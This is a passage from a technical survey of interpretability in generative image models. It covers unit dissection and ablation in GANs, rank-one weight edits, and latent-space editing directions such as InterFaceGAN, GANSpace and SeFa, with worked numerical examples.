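Modularity was also lower on tables, averaging 0.092 against 0.125 for dSprites. That is about a quarter less, though the abstract gives the gap as about 50%. Columns such as age, education and occupation are correlated, whereas dSprites was built by combining its factors independently. CelebA or another set of real photographs might therefore have given results like those for tables. Because dSprites was the only image set, the study can't show whether the gap comes from using tables rather than images or from correlations between the factors.

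Across all 75 models, CES and reconstruction error correlated at −0.886. A model that reconstructs badly has a decoder that barely responds to its code, so CES largely tracks reconstruction quality. Roy and colleagues see this as a result of how the bottleneck works rather than a flaw in the metric, but they recommend reporting both CES and reconstruction error. In the mediation analysis, every layer of every model now scored close to 1, as it must in a chain. They attribute the difference from their earlier results to the first study's convolutional encoders, though those were also chains.

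### The autoencoder inside latent diffusion

The VAE most people now use, without knowing it, is the one that compresses pictures for Stable Diffusion. Little of the above applies directly to it. Each position in its grid-shaped code holds four numbers and represents a block of 8×8 pixels. Changing one number alters the picture around that block. No single number could encode the pose of a face or the size of a dog, because these properties are spread over many positions.

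The four channels mostly hold local appearance. Image-generation programs use this to make previews without running the decoder. They multiply the four numbers at each position by a fixed 4×3 matrix, which gives a small, rough but recognisable colour picture. Coarse colour and brightness are therefore close to a linear function of the channels, but fine texture is not, and recovering it requires the full decoder.

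We have less reason to expect each channel to have a nameable meaning, because this autoencoder's slight KL penalty corresponds to a β close to zero. In the toy model, such a small β means almost no noise and almost no idle coordinates. That helps reconstruction, but in the account of Rolínek and colleagues, the noise is also what penalises rotations. One could rotate the four channels at every position, build the reverse rotation into the decoder, and get the same pictures. Diffusion training wouldn't favour either version, since Gaussian noise of equal strength in every channel has the same distribution after a rotation.

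Roy and colleagues name diffusion models as a next step for their framework. Their metrics would need adapting, because one can learn little about the picture from the average effect of one coordinate in 4,096. It would be more natural to shift one channel, or one direction across the four channels, over a whole region and then measure whether colour, brightness or texture changed there.

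## Single units inside a GAN generator

A GAN generator turns a latent code into an image through a dozen or more convolutional layers, often with hundreds of units each. Unlike a coordinate of the latent code, a unit is active at particular places in the image. If a unit is active wherever a tree appears, it may be related to trees.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, built a method on this. They studied Progressive GANs, whose training starts with tiny pictures and adds layers for larger ones. Each model had learned to produce one type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or living rooms, from the LSUN photo collection. If the picture will show a tree, a layer's activations must contain that information, because the later layers make the picture from those activations alone. The open question was whether the tree depends mainly on a small set of units in the layer.

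### How a unit gets its label

The first half of the method is correlational. A unit's map is usually smaller than the picture, so the program enlarges it to the same size. A threshold then turns the map into a mask of active pixels. Meanwhile a segmentation network, which has learned from labelled photographs, marks the generated picture pixel by pixel, using 336 object classes, 29 parts of objects and 25 materials. For each unit $u$ and concept $c$, the program computes the IoU of the two masks over many random codes:

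$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}.$$

Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged map, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold, and $s_c(x)$ is the segmentation of the image $x$. The unit's label is the concept with the highest IoU.

The IoU score depends on the threshold. In the earlier example, a unit active on 80 pixels overlapped a 100-pixel tree on 60 of them, for an IoU of 0.5. A lower threshold might give a mask of 200 pixels with 95 on the tree, for an IoU of 0.46. A higher threshold might give a mask of 40 pixels with 38 on the tree, for an IoU of 0.37.

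Bau and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy, measured on separate validation images. If the picture in the example has 1,000 pixels, this ratio is 0.23 for the low threshold, 0.24 for the middle one and 0.22 for the high one, so the middle threshold is best.

One unit in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matched tables surprisingly well, with an IoU of 0.34, even though the tables differed in colour, material, viewpoint and clutter. In that layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables. In layer 4 of a living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas.

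Such counts depend on the cut-off. When comparing models, the study counted a unit as matching a class if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75. These thresholds are low for large objects. Suppose a sofa covers 100 of 1,000 pixels, and a unit unrelated to sofas is also active on 100 pixels. If they overlap on 10 pixels, as expected by chance, the unit passes both thresholds, with an IoU of 10/190 = 0.053 and a pixel accuracy of 0.82.

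A comparison with human labels suggests that chance matches are not the main problem. Between five and nine crowd workers described, in a word or two, the patches that most activated each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room generator. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word. The automatic method gave a confident label to 154 of these units, and 104 of those labels matched the workers' word. Most of the rest differed slightly in specificity, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa". Other raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels.

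People rejected the five labels because they saw only the top 20 images, while the method counted over 1,000. One unit highlighted mostly sofas in the top images but mostly ceilings in the larger sample. People may have been wrong to reject that unit's label.

The method had no confident label for 47 of the 201 units that people could name, in some cases because its vocabulary lacked the word. For example, one unit was active on the white bars above and below letterboxed pictures, and the segmentation network has no class for those. More importantly, people did not agree on a word for the other 311 units, 61% of the layer, so the comparison cannot be used to judge how good the automatic labels for these units are. These units may respond to several unrelated things, or each may contribute a little to something that many units produce together.

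The segmentation network can also fail on unrealistic pictures. It detected "sky", "ground" and "building" in distorted bedrooms produced by an older GAN. Leaving out the units most active on unrealistic pictures removed these spurious labels.

### Where the object units are

What a unit matches depends heavily on the depth of its layer. In a living-room generator with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no units in the first layer matched anything, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and parts of objects. From layer 10 on, units matched materials, edges and colours. The generator seems to determine the rough layout of a scene before its surfaces.

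Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, dissected a kitchen generator with a similar result. Layer 5 matched the most object and part classes, with 19 units for objects, 41 for parts, six for colours and one for a material. In an image classifier, by contrast, object units were most common in the last convolutional layers. This makes sense because a classifier goes from pixels to concepts and a generator goes from concepts to pixels. A generator's lampshade unit is therefore active before the image contains a lampshade, unlike a classifier's airplane unit, which detects airplanes in an existing image.

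IoU values from the two studies aren't comparable. The later one used a fixed threshold that counted each unit as active on its top 1% of positions across all images. If a concept covers 10% of the image area, a unit active only on that concept can score at most 0.10, while an unrelated unit would score about 0.009. The later study's cut-off of 0.04 is therefore stricter than the earlier 0.05, at least for large objects.

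Even a good match leaves some doubt about what the unit does. Unit 314 in the kitchen generator matched parts of windows, and a threshold on its peak activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But Bau and colleagues also show kitchens with windows in which the unit was inactive, so something else in the layer must be able to produce windows.

### Switching units off and on

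The second half of *GAN Dissection* intervenes on a chosen set of units $U$, at every position or only at some. One intervention is ablation. The other, insertion, sets the units to constants $k$, which are their average activations at places where the concept normally appears. If $x_a$ is the picture after ablation and $x_i$ the picture after insertion, the average causal effect of the set on concept $c$ is

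$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)].$$

Suppose trees normally cover 10% of the area, 30% after insertion and 4% after ablation. The effect is 30% minus 4%, or 0.26. Dividing this by the normal 10% gives a normalised value of 2.6, which can be compared across common and rare objects. However, the effect would also be 0.26 if ablation left the trees at 10% and insertion raised them to 36%, even though the generator could then draw its usual trees without these units. Looking at the ablation and insertion results separately distinguishes the two cases.

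Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the problem is to find the right set. A layer with 512 units has about 4×10³⁵ different sets of 20, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues therefore gave every unit a weight $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that says how strongly to intervene on it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation by $1-\alpha_u$, and partial insertion replaces it with $\alpha_u k_u + (1-\alpha_u) r_u$. Gradient descent then looks for

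$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha\big(-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\|\alpha\|_2\big).$$

The penalty discourages intervening on units that contribute little. The search starts from the units' IoU scores, scaled so that the best match has weight 1. Half of the positions it samples are places where the concept appears, and half are places where insertion could make it appear. The final intervention uses only the 20 largest weights. The segmentation network both guides the search and measures the outcome, which raises the same concern as using CLIP to both tune and grade an edit.

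In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed 20 tree units from a church generator. This erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact. Where a tree had hidden part of a building, the new picture showed a building there. Later layers may have continued the wall from its surroundings, so this doesn't mean the generator had stored a complete building behind the tree.

### Units that cause visible defects

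Some images from a Progressive GAN contain blotches and smears. For each unit in layer 4, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most. They picked out 20 units whose images showed obvious defects. This took about ten minutes. They then ablated those units.

Ablating these units lowered FID from 43.16 to 27.14. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17, so the improvement depended on which units were removed. In a comparison based on 20,000 human judgments, people preferred the repaired picture to the original 72.4% of the time, against 49.9% for the random ablation.

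These figures describe the generator's worse pictures, because the 10,000 generated images in the FID test were selected for high activations on the defective units. Average output would have improved less. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the work, reports that FID fell from 52.87 to 32.11 in this test. These values differ a good deal from the ones above, but the relative improvement is about the same, at 39% in the summary and 37% here.

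An automatic search can find part of the hand-picked set. It generates 200,000 pictures and, for each unit, computes the FID of the 10,000 that activate it most. Of the 20 units with the worst scores, ten were also in the hand-picked set, compared with about one expected from a random choice.

### Chairs that stay and doors that don't appear

Ablating units removed some kinds of objects more completely than others. In a conference-room generator, ablating 20 units removed most of the people from 1,000 random pictures. Ablating other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains or most of the windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

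Bau and colleagues suggest that this reflects how optional the generator has learned each object to be. A room without chairs is hardly a conference room, but people may be present or absent. The results for windows support this idea, since windows were easy to remove from conference rooms but hard to remove from bedrooms, which almost always have them. In some scenes the windows shrank, or similar objects such as paintings took their place.

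A simpler explanation is that the experiment ablated too few units. It always ablated 20, so an object that depends on 60 would survive in reduced form, roughly as the chairs did. Both explanations could be true, because a generator that has to draw chairs in every picture may well use more units for them. Ablating progressively larger sets could help to distinguish them. The problem would have been redundancy if the chairs eventually vanished and the room stayed intact, whereas chairs would be tied to the rest of the scene if the room degraded first.

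Setting 20 door units in a church generator to the same fixed values at a single position of layer 4 often added a door if that position was on a building. The door's size, orientation, material and style suited the building. This worked particularly well where there was already a window. Existing doors grew larger. There was no visible effect in the sky or on a tree.

The study measured how much the insertion changed each later layer. The change grew until layer 12 and was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. So the later layers amplify the signal in suitable places and damp it elsewhere, though the study didn't establish how. "Door unit" is therefore shorthand for a unit that contributes to a signal that the rest of the network may or may not turn into a door.

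### What the generator never draws

Dissection can only label units for things that appear in the pictures. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) looked for things that the generator leaves out. They segmented 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 real ones, then compared the number of pixels in each object class. They summarised the difference with the Fréchet Segmentation Distance, which uses the FID formula with pixel counts in place of Inception features. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, an older design, 85.2 for a Progressive GAN and 22.6 for the later StyleGAN. The distance between two samples of real bedroom photographs was 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was more than sampling noise.

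The totals show which objects are too rare but not what happens in a particular scene. To find out, the researchers tried to make the generator reproduce real photographs. Finding a latent code that reproduces a given photograph is hard in a network of 15 layers, and a failure might only mean that the search got stuck. They therefore split the generator into a few early layers and the later ones, and searched for activations at the split. The later layers can make any picture the whole generator can make, given the right activations, so if they can't produce something, neither can the whole generator.

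To start the search, a second network, trained layer by layer to run the generator backwards, estimates a latent code. An optimiser then adds small corrections to the outputs of the generator's early layers until the picture is as close to the photograph as possible. On pictures that the generator itself had made, this method recovered the pixels with a correlation above 99%.

Reconstructions of real photographs often got the church right but completely omitted a large human figure in front of it, rather than blurring or deforming the person. The reconstructions also omitted fences. Together with the pixel counts, this is good evidence that the generator can't draw these things, but it isn't proof, because the optimiser penalises large corrections and so doesn't search everything the later layers could draw.

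Bau and colleagues left open why a GAN would omit people, who are more common in the training photographs than, say, fountains. One plausible reason is that a badly drawn person makes it easy for the discriminator to tell that a picture is fake, and the generator avoids this by leaving people out of a scene such as a churchyard.

### Changing one direction instead of thirty units

A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes produces images with text resembling stock-photo watermarks. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) used this text to test single units against another way of dividing up a layer. They treated the layer's weights as an associative memory, in which a key retrieves a value.

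In one example, a convolutional layer receives 512 channels and outputs 256, with a 3×3 kernel. The key $k$ is the vector of 512 input activations at one position. The value $v$ is the 3×3 patch of output that the key produces across all 256 channels, which is 2,304 numbers. Apart from nonlinear steps, the layer computes $v = Wk$. Similar places in different pictures, such as the tops of towers, have similar keys, so changing the value for one key changes all those places at once.

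The aim is a new matrix $W_1$ that returns a chosen value $v_*$ for a key $k_*$ and disturbs the other keys as little as possible. The least-squares solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad C = KK^{\top},$$

where $K$ holds the keys the layer normally receives, and the vector $\Lambda$ is chosen to make $W_1k_* = v_*$. The change has rank one, which means that it affects a key only in so far as the key has a component along the single direction $C^{-1}k_*$.

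Suppose the layer normally receives just two keys, (2, 0) and (0, 1), and we want to change its output for (1, 1) by Δ. Then $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and the direction is (¼, 1). The outputs for the two existing keys change by 0.4Δ and 0.8Δ. If we had used the direction of the new key itself, (1, 1), they would have changed by Δ and 0.5Δ. The squared changes sum to 0.80Δ² with the first direction and 1.25Δ² with the second. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the edit away from directions that existing keys use heavily. A real, nonlinear layer has no such formula for Λ, so the program finds Λ by gradient descent while keeping the direction fixed.

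For the watermark test, the researchers marked the text in ten pictures and found the 60 units most correlated with it. Of 1,000 unmodified pictures, 64 had a visible watermark in the middle and 26 had one at the bottom. Zeroing the top 30 units removed all the text in the middle but left six watermarks at the bottom. Zeroing all 60 left four and began to distort the churches. The rank-one edit left none and changed little else.

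The difference between six remaining watermarks and none is small, and the edit had an advantage because its target was an image from which the 30-unit ablation had already removed the watermark. The distortion is more informative. Units that contribute to watermark text also contribute to other features, so zeroing them removes those features too. Editing along a direction can target the combination of activations that occurs with the text and leave most of the others intact.

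The same method could replace objects as well as remove them. It turned church domes into spires on 92% of dome pixels and changed hardly anything elsewhere. Retraining all the generator's weights to make the same change succeeded on 41% and altered the surroundings far more. The method turned domes into trees on only 49% of the pixels, though the training photographs contain no examples of this.

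In a kitchen generator, using window units to add a window normally also adds reflections to shiny tabletops far from the window. After a rank-one change to one layer, adding a window made the reflections weaker. Bau and colleagues describe this as inverting a rule inside the model. The result shows that changing one direction is enough to reverse the relation, but not that the relation is stored there.

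### Single units in later models

By 2025, "unit" meant more than a single channel. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) uses the word for any part of a network that outputs a single number and can have its own meaning, including directions and sparse features. Single channels still matter in some designs, such as the StyleSpace channels of StyleGAN, but researchers can no longer assume that channels are the natural units of a generator.

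Research on diffusion models that reproduce training images almost exactly revived the claim that single neurons do specific jobs. *Finding NeMo* (2024) reports that individual neurons are responsible for this memorisation and proposes removing them as a permanent remedy. *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace* (2024) found that different groups of memorised prompts pointed to largely the same neurons, and took this as evidence that memorisation is localised. However, *Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the supposed memorisation weights from Stable Diffusion 1.4 did not remove the images from the model, and that different methods chose inconsistent sets of weights for the same image. Both the overlap and the inconsistency can be real, since the way a method searches may lead it to the same neurons repeatedly even if they don't store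 the image.

An experiment on a language model measures more cleanly what single-unit ablation can miss. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), one readable unit distinguished function words such as "the" from content words. Ablating it barely changed the model's predictions, but removing the corresponding direction from the whole layer's output damaged them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. The model used the information, but many units carried it, so losing any one made little difference. The surviving chairs and the 311 nameless units suggest that image generators might spread concepts in the same way. If they do, ablating units one at a time will understate what a layer does. This is one reason researchers moved from units to directions, and later to sparse features.

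## Directions in the latent space of a GAN

Changing the latent code affects every layer after it, but a well-chosen change can have as specific an effect as ablating a unit, which changes only one channel of one layer. For example, adding one vector to the code of a generated face makes the person look older, and adding another turns the head. The GAN's loss doesn't reward such vectors, so it isn't obvious why they exist.

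Part of the answer lies in the generator's first step. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, point out that in most GANs this step is affine, $y = Az + b$. If we add $\alpha n$ to the code, the result is

$$A(z+\alpha n) + b = y + \alpha An.$$

The first layer's activations therefore shift by the same vector, $\alpha An$, for every latent code. The later layers are nonlinear, so this shift can change different faces in different ways.

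Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, added the assumption that a flat boundary separates the codes of faces with a yes-or-no attribute, such as glasses, from the codes of faces without it. If $n$ is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary, then $n\cdot z$ is the signed distance of a code $z$ from the boundary. They modelled the attribute's score as proportional to this distance.

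When $z$ comes from a standard Gaussian, $n\cdot z$ does too. A step of 3 along $n$ can move a code's $n\cdot z$ from −1.5, lower than for 93% of random codes, to +1.5, higher than for 93%. This step doesn't change the code's length or its components perpendicular to $n$, so the edited code is still a typical input for the generator. Fewer than one random code in a million lies more than 5 units from the boundary. Beyond roughly that distance, the edited face no longer looked like the same person.

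### StyleGAN's three spaces

An older generator such as a Progressive GAN feeds $z$ only into its first layer. StyleGAN, by Karras, Laine and Aila, first passes $z$ through an eight-layer mapping network, which outputs a second code $w$, also of 512 numbers. The generator starts the image from a constant array and uses $w$ at every convolutional layer (18 layers for 1024×1024 faces). At each layer, an affine map turns $w$ into a style code, which sets the mean and variance of each channel. A researcher can therefore edit $z$, $w$ or the styles.

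Attributes are easier to vary along straight lines in $w$ than in $z$ because $w$ doesn't have to be Gaussian. Suppose the training photographs show old people with and without glasses, but young people only without. The Gaussian distribution of $z$ has no gaps, so the generator has to spread these three combinations over all of it, which bends the boundaries between them. In $w$, the mapping network can leave the region for young people with glasses empty, so age and glasses can each vary along a straight line.

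Feeding $w$ to each layer separately also lets a researcher add a vector to it at some layers but not others.

### The normal vector of a classifier

InterFaceGAN, the method of Shen and colleagues, needs labels for every attribute but gets them from a classifier. They generated 500,000 faces and scored them for smile, age, gender and glasses with a network trained on the annotated CelebA photographs. They computed head pose from the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and trained a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 70% of their latent codes. The SVM finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. The boundary's normal vector, scaled to length 1, is the direction for that attribute.

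For a Progressive GAN, the boundaries classified held-out codes from the two extremes with accuracy ranging from 95.6% for glasses to 100% for pose. These codes came from the most clear-cut 4% of the faces. On the other 480,000 codes, accuracy ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. Some of the drop may be due to the classifier's own mistakes, for example on middle-aged faces.

*InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, tested the directions causally by moving 2,000 codes along each one and scoring the resulting faces. In StyleGAN's $z$ space, the glasses direction raised the glasses score by 0.40, but also the age score by 0.37 and the male score by 0.24. In $w$, it raised the glasses score by 0.41 and every other score by less than 0.1. However, the same type of classifier supplied the labels and scored the edits.

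The effects were concentrated in a few layers. Applying the pose direction to only the first two layers changed the pose score by 0.42, compared with 0.51 for all 18. Applying the gender direction to only the next two layers changed the gender score by 0.44, compared with 0.45 for all 18. The last ten layers had almost no effect on any of the five attributes, probably because they mostly control skin colour and background texture, which the classifier doesn't score.

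The labels can also describe image quality. Shen and colleagues marked 4,000 flawed Progressive GAN faces by hand, and moving latent codes along the resulting direction repaired some of the flaws.

### Ageing a face without adding glasses

If attribute scores are linear in a Gaussian $z$, the correlation between two attributes across random faces equals the cosine of the angle between their directions. Shen and colleagues found that the two values were close, with a cosine of 0.38 and a correlation of 0.35 for age and glasses, 0.49 and 0.42 for age and gender, and 0.52 and 0.47 for gender and glasses. Moving along the age direction therefore tends to add glasses and make the face more masculine, which matches how these traits occur together in the training photographs.

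Projection can remove an unwanted direction. Suppose the directions for age and glasses have a cosine of 0.5. In the plane that contains both, let glasses be $g = (1, 0)$ and age $a = (0.5, 0.87)$, and let each score rise by 1 for a step of 1 along its own direction. A step of 1 along $a$ then raises the age score by 1 and the glasses score by 0.5. Subtracting the part of $a$ that lies along $g$ gives

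$$a' = a - (a\cdot g)\,g = (0.5,\,0.87) - 0.5\,(1,\,0) = (0,\,0.87).$$

The remaining vector is perpendicular to $g$, so moving along it leaves the glasses score unchanged. Its length is 0.87. After it is rescaled to length 1, each step along it raises the age score by 0.87, so the same amount of ageing requires a step about 15% longer. If the cosine between the two directions were 0.9, the step would need to be 2.3 times as long, and a longer step is more likely to turn the face into someone else's.

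Removing two directions from a third takes more care if the two are not perpendicular. If we subtract the age part and the gender part of the glasses direction separately, the result has a dot product of −0.25 with the age direction, given the measured cosines. Adding glasses would then make people look younger. Shen and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the projection onto the plane that age and gender span. By their cosines, this leaves 84% of the glasses direction's length.

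Projection didn't help in StyleGAN's $w$ space. The age and glasses directions there were already almost perpendicular, so there was almost nothing to subtract, and ageing a face still added glasses. Shen and colleagues describe the age direction as including glasses.

Cosines are less informative in $w$ because the codes vary more along some directions than others. If their variance is 4 along one axis and 1 along the other, the perpendicular directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) give scores with a correlation of 0.6. This explains why the cosines in $w$ no longer match the correlations in the data, but it doesn't explain the added glasses. Under the linear model, a step along one of two perpendicular directions would still leave the other score unchanged. The model therefore fails here, either because the generator's response is nonlinear or because the SVM's normal is not the direction along which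 glasses appear.

### Principal components

InterFaceGAN can find only attributes that a classifier can score. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) instead looks for the directions along which the latent codes vary most. For StyleGAN, it draws many random $z$, computes the corresponding $w$ and runs principal component analysis on the $w$ vectors. Adding a multiple of a component to $w$ edits the image. The search needs no labels, though a person has to look at each component afterwards and name it. The method wouldn't work on $z$, because a standard Gaussian varies equally in every direction.

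BigGAN, a generator trained on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, has no $w$. For this model, Härkönen and colleagues analyse the activations of the first linear layer. Each sample $j$ then has a coordinate $x_j$ along a given component, and they look for the latent vector $u$ that minimises

$$\sum_j \|u\,x_j - z_j\|^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad u = \frac{\sum_j x_j z_j}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The vector $u$ is a weighted sum of the codes, in which codes with large coordinates count most.

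In all the models examined, large changes of viewpoint and layout were confined to about the first 20 components. For StyleGAN2, 100 of the 512 components were enough to describe a picture's overall appearance. In a cat generator, fixing the first eight coordinates and randomising the other 504 kept the pose and camera angle but changed the cat and the background. Fixing eight random directions instead preserved almost nothing. This shows that the components differ from random directions, although the evidence is example images rather than quantitative scores.

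A single principal component often mixes several properties. For example, the second component found in a face generator turned the head and also changed apparent gender. Applying it to only the first three layers gave a purer rotation. Palaev, Lukmanov and Khan (2023), in *Exploring Semantic Variations in GAN Latent Spaces via Matrix Factorization*, also found GANSpace's edits highly entangled, and got better edits by replacing PCA with independent component analysis (ICA).

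PCA can't distinguish two components of equal variance from a rotated version of the same pair, and a VAE's coordinates have the same problem. ICA searches for statistically independent coordinates, and it can distinguish them from rotated ones if they aren't Gaussian. According to Härkönen and colleagues, the coordinates of StyleGAN2's $w$ aren't Gaussian.

### Eigenvectors of the weights

Shen and Zhou dispensed with samples as well as labels. Their method, SeFa, looks for the unit vectors that change the first step's output most:

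$$n^* = \arg\max_{\|n\|=1} \|An\|^2.$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$ with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if $A$ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), then $A^{\top}A$ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length 1 along the first eigenvector moves the output by 3, and a step of the same length along the second moves it by 1. For StyleGAN, $A$ is the map from $w$ to the styles, and the program stacks the matrices of all the layers under study. The computation takes less than a second per model.

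Only some eigenvectors are useful. Ten annotators looked at the top 50 directions for each group of layers. For the lowest layers of an anime-face generator, they counted 12 that obviously changed the picture and 12 that were meaningful. For the middle layers, both counts were 26.

Shen and Zhou also compared SeFa with InterFaceGAN on a Progressive GAN. The table gives the average change in three classifier scores after moving along each direction.

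| Direction | Male | Age | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN, gender | +0.59 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, age | +0.35 | +0.50 | +0.08 |
| InterFaceGAN, glasses | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| SeFa, gender | +0.55 | +0.46 | +0.09 |
| SeFa, age | −0.25 | +0.34 | +0.10 |

SeFa's gender direction also ages the face considerably, and SeFa found no separate direction for glasses. Shen and Zhou explain that glasses are too small a variation to meet SeFa's objective, which favors directions that cause a large change in the first layer's output. Such directions don't always match the properties people care about. InterFaceGAN uses labels to find its directions, but its glasses direction still raised the male score more than the glasses score.

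On StyleGAN faces, people preferred SeFa's edits to GANSpace's 59% of the time. *OptGAN* (2022) argues that the two methods are closely related, since GANSpace performs PCA on the codes and SeFa roughly performs it on the weights. They find the same directions if the codes form a round Gaussian and GANSpace analyses the output of an affine first layer with weights $A$. The covariance of that output is $AA^{\top}$, and regressing its principal components back onto the codes gives the eigenvectors of $A^{\top}A$, which SeFa computes exactly and GANSpace estimates by sampling. With StyleGAN the two can differ, because the spread of $w$ depends on the mapping network, which SeFa doesn't examine.

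### Directions that a second network can tell apart

Voynov and Babenko (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, trained the directions themselves. The columns $d_1,\dots,d_K$ of a matrix $D$ hold the candidates. In each training step, the program draws a code $z$, a direction number $k$ and a step size $\varepsilon$ between −6 and 6, and generates the two pictures $G(z)$ and $G(z+\varepsilon d_k)$. A second network, the reconstructor $R$, receives both pictures and predicts $k$ and $\varepsilon$. The generator stays fixed while $D$ and $R$ train together:

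$$\min_{D,R}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,k,\varepsilon}\big[L_{\text{class}}(k,\hat k) + 0.25\,|\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon|\big].$$

The classification loss falls when each direction changes the picture in its own recognisable way. The loss on the step size discourages directions that abruptly turn every picture into the same one. The columns must have length 1. Otherwise they grew very long, because a huge shift produces nearly the same picture from every code, which makes the shift easy to recognise.

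The method uses no labels in training. To evaluate it, Voynov and Babenko reported how often a reconstructor identified the correct direction. They also asked eleven people with a machine-learning background whether each direction consistently changed one easily named property. They compared the learned directions with random ones and with the coordinate axes of $z$.

| | Digits | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | ImageNet |
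|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructor accuracy, random | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Reconstructor accuracy, learned | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Judged interpretable, random | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Judged interpretable, axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Judged interpretable, learned | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

On celebrity faces, the learned directions were far easier for the reconstructor to identify than random ones, but people found them hardly more interpretable. On ImageNet, they did only slightly better than the coordinate axes of BigGAN's latent space. The axes probably did well because BigGAN also feeds the latent code directly into its later layers. Most of the interpretable axes changed colour or texture, which is consistent with this explanation.

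In BigGAN, the method found a direction that turns the background white and leaves the object intact, which few people would have thought to label. Voynov and Babenko used it to make object masks automatically and trained a segmentation network on them. On a standard test set of real photographs, the network's average error per pixel was 0.099, competitive with methods that used similar supervision. *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods* (2022) applied the same procedure to medical generators, partly because it doesn't force the directions to be perpendicular.

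### Single style channels

StyleGAN's finest control is a single number in one layer's style code, which adjusts one channel over the whole image. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2021), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, examined these numbers one at a time. They found channels with a local effect by computing which parts of the picture respond to a small change in each channel and comparing those parts with a segmentation of the image. They found channels for a chosen attribute by taking a small set of example pictures with that attribute and looking for the channels whose values differed most consistently from the average. Many channels each controlled one local attribute. On the DCI scores, the style space did better than $w$, which did better than $z$.

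Style edits can be more precise than edits to $w$ because they can change one style channel at a time. The style codes together contain several thousand numbers, but they are an affine function of the 512 numbers in $w$. A change to $w$ therefore usually moves many style channels at once, and in general no change to $w$ moves just one. The drawback of editing a single channel is that it gives the generator a combination of styles it never received in training.

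### How far a direction reaches

Some changes to an image can't be fully made by moving further along a direction. In *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2020) trained directions for simple changes such as zooming, shifting and recolouring. A program alters a generated picture, and the training looks for the vector $n$ that makes $G(z+\alpha n)$ match the altered version, so no human labels are needed. The generators could make these changes only partly, and they reproduced biases of the training photographs, such as centred objects. Jahanian and colleagues hypothesised that how far a direction can shift the output depends on how varied the training images are.

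Härkönen and colleagues found no direction in StyleGAN2's face model that moved the face sideways, because the training photographs were carefully aligned. They also found that a direction that gave adults wrinkles had no significant effect on children. In their experiments, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, plausibly because car advertisements show sports cars that way.

Moving along a direction can still produce features that were rare in the training data. Shen and colleagues could turn faces to near-profile and add glasses to many of them, even though the training photographs contained few examples of either. Making people younger produced children with StyleGAN but not with the Progressive GAN, which was trained on a less varied collection. Schaerf (2024) concludes more generally, in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, that a direction works only to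 the extent that the model has learned the feature.

The classifier that supplies the labels also imposes limits. InterFaceGAN trains on the faces with the most extreme scores, so its "old" direction points towards whatever the faces scored as oldest share, including glasses. A binary gender label forces varied faces into two groups. With methods that don't use labels, the same problem arises later, when someone names a component "gender".

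Choosing a step size also involves a compromise. *High Resolution Face Editing with Masked GAN Latent Code Optimization* (2021) reran InterFaceGAN on StyleGAN2 and found that small steps barely changed the attribute, while large steps usually changed the person's identity.

### Real photographs

A photograph has no latent code, so editing it with a GAN requires inversion, the search for a code that reproduces the photograph. Bau and colleagues combined an encoder, a network that estimates the code, with an optimiser that refines the estimate. Shen and colleagues tested the two approaches separately. Optimisation preserved identity and detail better but took about three minutes per image, while the encoder took less than 0.1 seconds.

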